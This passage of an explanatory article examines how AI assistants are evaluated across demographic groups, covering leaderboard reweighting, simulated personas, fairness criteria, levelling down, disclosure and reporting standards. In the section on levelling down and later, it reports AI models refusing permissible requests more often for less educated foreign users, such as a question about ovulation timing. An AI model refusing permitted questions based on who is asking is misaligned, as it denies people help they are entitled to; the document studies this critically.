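HUMAINE adds together the adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics, so it assumes that being over 55 changes a person's preferences by the same amount whether the person is Black or White. If assistant A appeals to older White people but not to older Black people, the statistical model will average the two groups' preferences and describe neither group well.

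The additive structure is practical because the evaluator needs only the population share of each age band, ethnic group and party. To adjust separately for combined groups, the evaluator would also need to know the share of, say, Black Labour voters over 55, and have enough of them in the sample. As with the 72 combinations calculated earlier, many of HUMAINE's combined groups are too small. Its three traits form 96 groups, and nearly half have fewer than 100 comparisons.

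The researchers defend the simpler model in an appendix, where they compare the tie rates of pairs of traits with an additive model's predictions. In the United States, combinations of age and politics explained only 7 percent of the variation in tie rates, but combinations of age and ethnicity explained 41 percent. In Britain the figures ranged from 29 to 50 percent. The researchers conclude that the additive model may fit some combinations poorly, but they accept this because the model is easier to interpret and less likely to fit noise.

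This check measures how often people declare ties, not which model they prefer, so it doesn't settle the matter. Two groups could have identical tie rates and opposite favourites. The percentages are also shares of a variation that is small overall. The largest departure from the additive prediction in the United States was two percentage points, which chance could explain in a group with 170 observations. In Britain it was 8.5 points, but some British groups were very small, with 26 observations for Black supporters of Reform UK. A better check would add one combination at a time to the statistical model and test whether the model then predicts new votes more accurately.

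The researchers did not adjust for gender or education, and they list both as future work. Suppose A leads B by 0.20 among graduates at every age and trails by 0.10 among everyone else. A sample with 60 percent graduates would give A a lead of 0.08. In a population with 30 percent graduates, B would lead by 0.01. Weighting by age would not correct the error, because each age band in the sample would still contain too many graduates.

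Participants also chose their own topics, and the study didn't control for their difficulty. Older people may have preferred Gemini because they like its style or because they asked about subjects it handles well. A developer who wants to serve older users better needs to know which, but the reason hardly matters for a ranking as long as people of each age in the population ask about subjects similar to those chosen by participants of that age.

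### What weighting can't repair

Post-stratification assumes that the participants in each group resemble the people in that group of the population. Everyone in HUMAINE belongs to an online panel and does paid tasks on a computer. A 65-year-old who does this is probably more comfortable with technology than most people that age. Giving older participants more weight corrects the sample's age distribution, but it also gives more weight to people who are unusual for their age in this way.

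The error can be large enough to change a close result. In population 1, A leads by 0.014. Suppose that the panel never reaches 30 percent of older people, and that A trails by 0.37 among them instead of 0.25. That alone would eliminate A's lead. The same error would leave most of a 0.20 lead intact, so evaluators can use such calculations to judge which results depend on the panel.

The paper's discussion of limitations covers the two countries, the missing traits, the short conversations and the restriction to text, but not how panel members differ from other people. Measuring comfort with computers and weighting by it would help if population figures for it existed. Without them, the evaluator could recruit a smaller sample another way, such as by post, and check whether older people in it have the same preferences as those on the panel.

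HUMAINE also leaves out most of the features that a consumer product adds to a model. Prolific reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models, and used default settings. Participants therefore had none of the memory, and little of the design, that they would find in ChatGPT or Gemini. The comparison of programming interfaces with chat interfaces showed that the order of models can change between the two. The leaderboard can help a buyer choose which assistants to test, but it does not replace testing the actual products.

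Prolific has a commercial interest in the result. It sells access to research participants and uses the HUMAINE method to advertise evaluators with specified demographics to AI companies. A finding that results depend on who is asked helps that business. But Prolific also published the 1 percent figure, which weakens the case for paying for demographic detail. Outsiders can use the public votes to repeat the main analysis, but they can't check whether topics explain the age differences because Prolific does not release the conversations.

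### Simulated members of small groups

When a group has too few members in the sample, an evaluator might ask a language model to answer as one of them, using a prompt such as "You are a Black woman aged 60 with a college degree." This would be far cheaper than recruiting more people. Three studies from 2026 tested whether such simulated people answer like real ones. Their results are discouraging, though the evidence is indirect because they used ratings of texts and survey questions, not choices between assistants.

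Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, had 23 open-weight models rate how offensive, polite or intimate short texts were, and compared each model's ratings with those of people from the group named in the prompt. Among models trained to follow instructions, as commercial assistants are, naming a group moved the ratings slightly closer to those of White people and men, and further from those of Black people, Asian people and women.

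The effect was worst for offensiveness ratings, where telling a model to answer as a Black person reduced its similarity to Black raters by 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is roughly equivalent to moving 30 percent of the ratings one step further from the right answer on the five-point rating scale. Black raters did find the texts more offensive than average, but the prompt exaggerated the difference by about half. Women rated the texts almost the same as everyone else, yet models told to answer as women gave higher ratings. The models' ratings seem to reflect a stereotype of who takes offence.

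Larger models were no better at using the prompts. Leaving the group out of the prompt does not solve the problem either, because without a profile the models were closest to White and college-educated raters. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that such prompts should not replace recruiting people from the groups of interest.

A population ranking also requires a model to assign the differences to the right groups. Da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Population Fidelity*, using survey questions about happiness, politics, religious attendance and trust. They divided the respondents into more than 600 groups by country, age, education and other traits. Seven recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, and one older model then answered as members of each group.

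The accuracy score measures how close the simulated answers were to each group's real answers, and the structure score measures whether the same pairs of groups were similar or different in both. Over 164 combinations of model version, question and method, the median was about 0.83 for accuracy and 0.06 for structure, each out of a maximum of 1. The simulated answers were often roughly right for a typical group but contained almost no information about which groups differ. Training the models further on survey answers from Germany or Mexico did not improve this.

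The invented case shows why that makes reweighting fail. Suppose simulated users give A its extra 0.30 among older people instead of young people. If the three age groups are equally large, A's average lead is still 0.05, so the overall result looks right. In population 2, however, the estimate becomes 0.05 − 0.06 + 0.15 = +0.14 instead of −0.04, and the evaluator picks the wrong assistant.

Adding more demographic detail to the prompt doesn't reliably help. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested every combination of up to nine traits on five open models. Agreement with real raters usually peaked at one to three traits and fell when the prompt included all of them. For politeness, four of the five models did best with no traits, and adding race lowered Llama's agreement from 0.35 to 0.25, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

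The peak is partly a product of the method, because there are 56 ways to choose three of the eight traits but only one way to include them all, which gave the best three-trait profile many more chances to score well by luck. But this doesn't explain why the full set was often significantly worse than no profile. The small groups that evaluators most want to fill are usually defined by several traits, so they would need the longest prompts.

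Some benchmarks simulate the whole conversation. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, compared ten models using simulated users and an LLM judge, and the ranking changed with the age of the user in the scenario. This method can show that a model behaves differently toward a teenager and a pensioner, but not which model real teenagers or pensioners would prefer.

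For a small group, partial pooling is the safer choice because it relies on real votes and gives a wide margin of error when there are few of them. An evaluator who still wants to use simulated people should first test them on a group with plenty of real participants. If the simulation can't reproduce how that group's preferences differ from everyone else's, the evaluator has no reason to trust it for a group where it can't be checked.

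## Judging a gap and reporting it

An evaluator who has measured a gap still has to decide whether it matters and which assistant to recommend. More data alone can't settle these questions, because people disagree about what a fair result would be.

### Competing criteria

*Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2022) turns several theories from political philosophy into criteria for software that makes decisions about people. Under the egalitarian criterion, every group should get the same expected benefit. Under the maximin criterion, the best option gives the worst-off group the most benefit. Under the sufficientarian criterion, every group must be above a fixed threshold. An evaluator of assistants can apply these criteria by using each group's average score in place of its benefit, alongside the usual criterion of the highest overall average.

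In the invented table at the start, assistant A scored 80 for group 1 and 70 for group 2, and assistant B scored 75 and 74.

| Criterion | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 75 | 74.5 | A |
| Smallest gap | 10 | 1 | B |
| Best result for the worse-served group | 70 | 74 | B |
| At least 72 for every group | Fails | Passes | B |

A wins only on the average score, and that result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the groups are of equal size. B would have the higher average if group 2 made up more than 5/9 of users (about 56 percent). The second is that a point for group 1 counts as much as a point for group 2. Prioritarians reject this assumption because they count everyone's benefit but give extra weight to people who are worse off. If each of group 2's points counts k times as much as one of group 1's, B is better when 75 + 74k exceeds 80 + 70k, that is, when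 k is above 1.25.

Whether an assistant meets the minimum standard depends on where the evaluator sets it. Both assistants pass at 65 and fail at 78. The evaluator should therefore choose the threshold before seeing the scores and base it on what users need, such as the accuracy below which health advice is unsafe to follow. Sampling error can also make the result uncertain. If B's 74 came from 170 people whose scores had a standard deviation of 20, its margin of error would be three points, so B would not have clearly passed a standard of 72.

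All four criteria rest on the judgement that a point on the scale is a fixed amount of benefit. Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2022), in *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*, identify six value judgements in assessing a decision system, including which criterion to choose and how to measure benefit. Four points of accuracy on health questions may matter more to someone who can't afford a doctor than to someone who can.

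Evaluators also have to judge which features give people an equal claim to the benefit. Under OpenAI's rules for under-18s, for example, age is a reason to refuse romantic roleplay but not to refuse help with schoolwork.

### Closing a gap by making service worse

Suppose the maker of assistant A retrains it, and it now scores 71 for group 1 and 70 for group 2. The gap has shrunk from ten points to one, but only because group 1's score fell by nine points while group 2's stayed the same. A report that gave only the gap would make A look as fair as B, although B scores four points higher for both groups.

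Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use "levelling down" to describe narrowing a gap by making the better-off group worse off. Their main example is an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among White patients. The developer can first reclassify some doubtful Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. Once further changes of this kind would cause too many false alarms, the developer can still narrow the gap by reclassifying some doubtful White patients as low risk, but then the system misses more of their cancers and no Black patient benefits.

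Software can narrow a gap by making results worse for the better-off group, even if nobody intends it. A typical method looks for the most accurate system that gives equal results across groups on some measure. Changing decisions in borderline cases reduces accuracy the least, so the method raises one group's results and lowers the other's until they are equal. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example from the fairness toolkit Fairlearn with each of three fairness measures. Each time, the result for the better-off group fell as the result for the other rose. They also cite a computer vision study in which most fairness methods reduced the detection rate for every group.

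These examples come from systems that sort people into categories, but an assistant's maker could also close a gap by treating some users worse. In the MIT study, Claude 3 Opus refused less educated foreign users more often than others. Refusing all users at that higher rate would eliminate the gap.

Mittelstadt and colleagues object only to losses that do nothing for the worse-served group. If raising the quality of group 2's answers by five points unavoidably lowered group 1's by two, many people would accept the trade. A gap can also be harmful in itself when users compete. If an assistant writes better job applications for one group, the other group's chances fall even if its own applications are good. For a medical question, however, nobody gains when someone else gets a worse answer.

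As an alternative, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose that developers set a minimum rate that every group must reach. This usually reduces overall accuracy more than bringing the groups to a level between their current rates, because the system has to change answers it was more confident in. They still consider a gap useful as a warning that something may be wrong, but see a problem when developers use it to choose which system to release.

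### When different answers are fair

Supporters of adaptation argue that people want different things. A beginner may want fewer technical terms and an expert more, so giving both the same answer would serve one of them badly. Letting people choose between assistants has the same appeal. If everyone in group 1 used A and everyone in group 2 used B, the scores would be 80 and 74. Their average would be 77, higher than either assistant's average alone. The gap would be six points instead of B's one, but nobody would be worse off than if everyone used B.

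The other side holds that accuracy, refusals and respect are not matters of taste. No plausible preference would justify Claude's refusal to tell a less educated foreign user when ovulation usually occurs. Users also can't see what other people receive, so they have no reason to complain or switch. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about incident-reporting systems. Users report failures they recognise, and they may not notice a harm that is subtle and constant.

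The argument for adaptation applies to length, format, tone, the choice of examples and the amount of explanation, while the argument against it applies to factual accuracy, whether the assistant answers a permissible question and whether it treats the user with respect. An evaluator can therefore accept differences between groups in the use of headings and still object to differences in refusals.

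Simplifying an answer may change only its wording, which is a matter of taste, or it may remove important facts, such as a drug's main side effect. To tell which has happened, an evaluator can list the facts a person needs to act on the answer and count how many appear in each group's version. If the simplified version contains them all, the difference is one of style.

Even for matters of taste, a user's group is a poor guide to what the user wants. For example, the autistic adults Wohn and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether cautious advice was welcome. An assistant that adapts to a stated preference, such as "keep it short," avoids this problem. It also lets users change their minds, which they can't do if they don't know the assistant has drawn a conclusion about them.

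### Who has to act

Raman and colleagues divide responsibility between providers, who make a model available to others, and deployers, who build it into a product. If a bank's customer service chatbot runs on an OpenAI model, the bank is the deployer and OpenAI is the provider. OpenAI is both provider and deployer for ChatGPT.

They argue that providers should study how their development decisions affect fairness later, including which biases survive further training. Providers that can't afford this research should disclose enough for outsiders to do it. Providers should also disclose which deployers use their models and for what. Otherwise, when a product treats some users worse than others, the provider and the deployer can each blame the other.

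Deployers are closer to the users, so Raman and colleagues ask them to disclose which social groups their users belong to, how the product stores and uses personal information, and what people use it for. Without information about personalization, outsiders can't tell whether an assistant is following a user's wishes or a stereotype. Sensitive details could go only to auditors and public agencies.

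They also ask deployers to run evaluations before and after release, use both real and artificial data, and involve both staff and outsiders. They cite OpenAI's study of names as one that needed internal data. But they want outside auditors to have better access and legal protection, because a company's priorities limit what its staff examine.

Raman and colleagues reject uniform requirements for outputs, such as a rule that the selection rate for one group must be at least 80 percent of the rate for another. A general-purpose model has too many uses for one threshold to suit them all, and a change that helps in one use can cause harm in another. For example, a model trained never to produce racist language may be unable to find the clauses in old property deeds that barred people of certain races from owning a home. They call "debiasing" a model impossible in one version of the paper and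 a challenge in another.

This argument is strong against a single rule for every model but weaker against rules for a finished assistant, because the company that runs ChatGPT can find out what people use it for. A requirement that an assistant answer the same harmless factual question for every user would not depend much on context. Raman and colleagues want providers to fix clear and egregious problems, and they concede that disclosure does not guarantee accountability. Mittelstadt and colleagues' minimum rates show that a rule about outcomes need not require equal outcomes. A regulator could require disclosure from all deployers and set minimum standards for a few well-understood uses.

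### What companies publish and what the law requires

Laboratories publish little about how well their assistants serve different groups of users. OpenAI lists only one bias test in the system card for GPT-5.6, the comparison of women's and men's names. It also reports how well GPT-6 Astra follows its rules for users under 18. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, but the categories are risks such as self-harm and eating disorders, so the results don't show whether teenagers get good help with homework. In its summary of the study of names, OpenAI refers readers to the system card for the older GPT-4o for an analysis of voice input by speaker group.

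Anthropic tests for other kinds of bias. A 2026 system card has sections on political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which tests for stereotypes about people described in a question. An earlier card has a section on factual honesty in several languages, which is closer to a comparison of user groups because users write in different languages.

Political even-handedness gets more attention partly because US government procurement rules have made it a business risk. Fortune (2025) reports scores from an Anthropic test: 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. A low score suggests that people on one side of politics may get less help with political requests, but it doesn't show whether they get worse answers about anything else.

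In a 2025 review of European and American rules, Raman and colleagues found no duty to measure or publish answer quality by user group. The EU's AI Act has provisions against discrimination, but its criteria for high-risk systems emphasise health and safety. Its requirement for representative data applies to those systems. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models prioritises serious incidents over the combined effect of many slightly biased answers. The American executive orders they examined either did not mention discrimination or were too general to require anything specific.

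General discrimination law may still apply, since in some countries, including Britain, it covers services as well as employment. But a ban on discrimination does not by itself require a company to look for it, and users who can't see each other's answers will struggle to bring a case.

### Remedies and their side effects

The right remedy depends on whether the gap comes from how the assistant treats people, how they write or how they judge the answers.

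Further training is the best-supported way to reduce a gap in treatment. In OpenAI's study of names, it removed most of the measured stereotyping, but the study does not show that training closes gaps in accuracy or gaps caused by less fluent English. Training can also make a model less useful for other work, as in the example of the property deeds, and it can narrow a gap by making results worse for the better-served group. The developer should therefore compare each group's score before and after training, as well as the gap.

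Correcting for style adjusts the comparison rather than the assistant. It is meant for when people or LLM judges reward features such as length. OpenAI does this for HealthBench, its test of health answers, because longer answers have more chances to meet the grading criteria. The correction deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and gives shorter answers a corresponding bonus. It can change which model scores higher. GPT-5.5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by 58.4 to 55.6 before the correction, but Sol led by 57.0 to 56.5 after it.

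Using one length correction for everyone can create a false gap between user groups. Suppose beginners need 500 more characters of explanation than experts. An assistant that gives beginners this extra explanation would lose about three points among them for doing so. An evaluator should report results with and without the correction, and check whether each group finds the longer answers more useful.

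Modest evidence supports personalization. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, people chose the model adapted to their own ratings slightly more often than the one trained on everyone's. However, the memory an assistant uses to adapt can also hold the details that, in other tests, led models to refuse more requests or give worse answers. Personalization also requires the company to keep personal information, which users may not have meant to share for that purpose.

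Telling a model how to behave can work better than describing the user to it. In Gupta and Buryi's tests, instructing models not to encourage neurodivergent users to hide their traits worked much better than giving the models a user profile that included a diagnosis. Users can give such instructions only if they know what to ask for, so developers may need to build some in.

Offering several assistants helps only if people can tell which one suits them. In the invented example, if people chose between A and B at random, the average score would be 74.75, below the 75 that A achieves alone. Offering both would beat offering only A if more than 56 percent of each group chose the assistant that scores higher for that group. Many people may instead choose the brand they know. An organisation could improve their choices by letting them try both assistants on the same task, but this would not reveal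 errors that users can't recognise. The organisation would also have to pay for and support two products.

### What a report must state

The evaluator should report whom the result describes, how certain it is and what the evaluation left out. The table lists the essential items, with examples from the invented assistants' scores for two age groups. Each person used both assistants.

| Item | Example |
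|---|---|
| Population | Adults in Britain who use an AI assistant at least monthly |
| Recruitment | Paid members of an online panel, invited by age |
| Product, version and date | Consumer apps, standard paid plans, memory off, 2 to 13 November 2026, with the model names shown in each app |
| Group sizes | 170 people aged 18 to 34, and 170 aged 55 and over |
| Score for each group | A: 80 and 70; B: 75 and 74 |
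| Interaction | 9 points (95 percent interval 5 to 13) |
| Comparisons tried | 12 interactions (four traits, three outcomes); age and task success named in advance |
| Missing groups | Under-18s, people outside online panels, people who don't write English |

The interval for the interaction assumes that the difference between a person's two scores has a standard deviation of 20. On the same assumption, A's average lead of 0.5 points has an interval from −1.6 to 2.6, so the results don't establish an overall winner. They still show that A is better for the younger group, by two to eight points, and B is better for the older group, by one to seven. Readers given only the averages would have concluded that the two assistants were tied.

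The report should include each group's scores, because the gap alone doesn't show levelling down, where the gap narrows because results for the better-served group fall. Mittelstadt and colleagues found that fairness reports usually combine the groups' results into one measure of inequality, which hides any such fall. Separate scores also let readers apply whichever criterion of fairness they prefer.

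Readers need to know how many comparisons were made to judge how easily chance could have produced the finding. With 12 independent tests at the usual threshold of 0.05 and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result is 46 percent. The nine-point interaction would remain significant after correction for all 12, but one with a p-value of 0.03 would not.

In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI predicted how often the new model would break its content rules, compared the rates with those of GPT-5.5, and disclosed that it had used a significance threshold of 0.1 without correcting for multiple comparisons. With ten independent categories, this method would have a 65 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. The disclosure is useful because readers know to treat the two significant changes OpenAI found with caution.

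A report needs to state which groups a study left out, since readers may otherwise assume that a study without a reported gap found equal service for everyone. OpenAI notes in its summary of the study of names that the work mainly covered English, two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. Some groups will be missing for good reason. Raman and colleagues point out that disclosing their identity can be unsafe for people such as non-citizens and queer users, so an evaluator may have to leave these groups out and say so.
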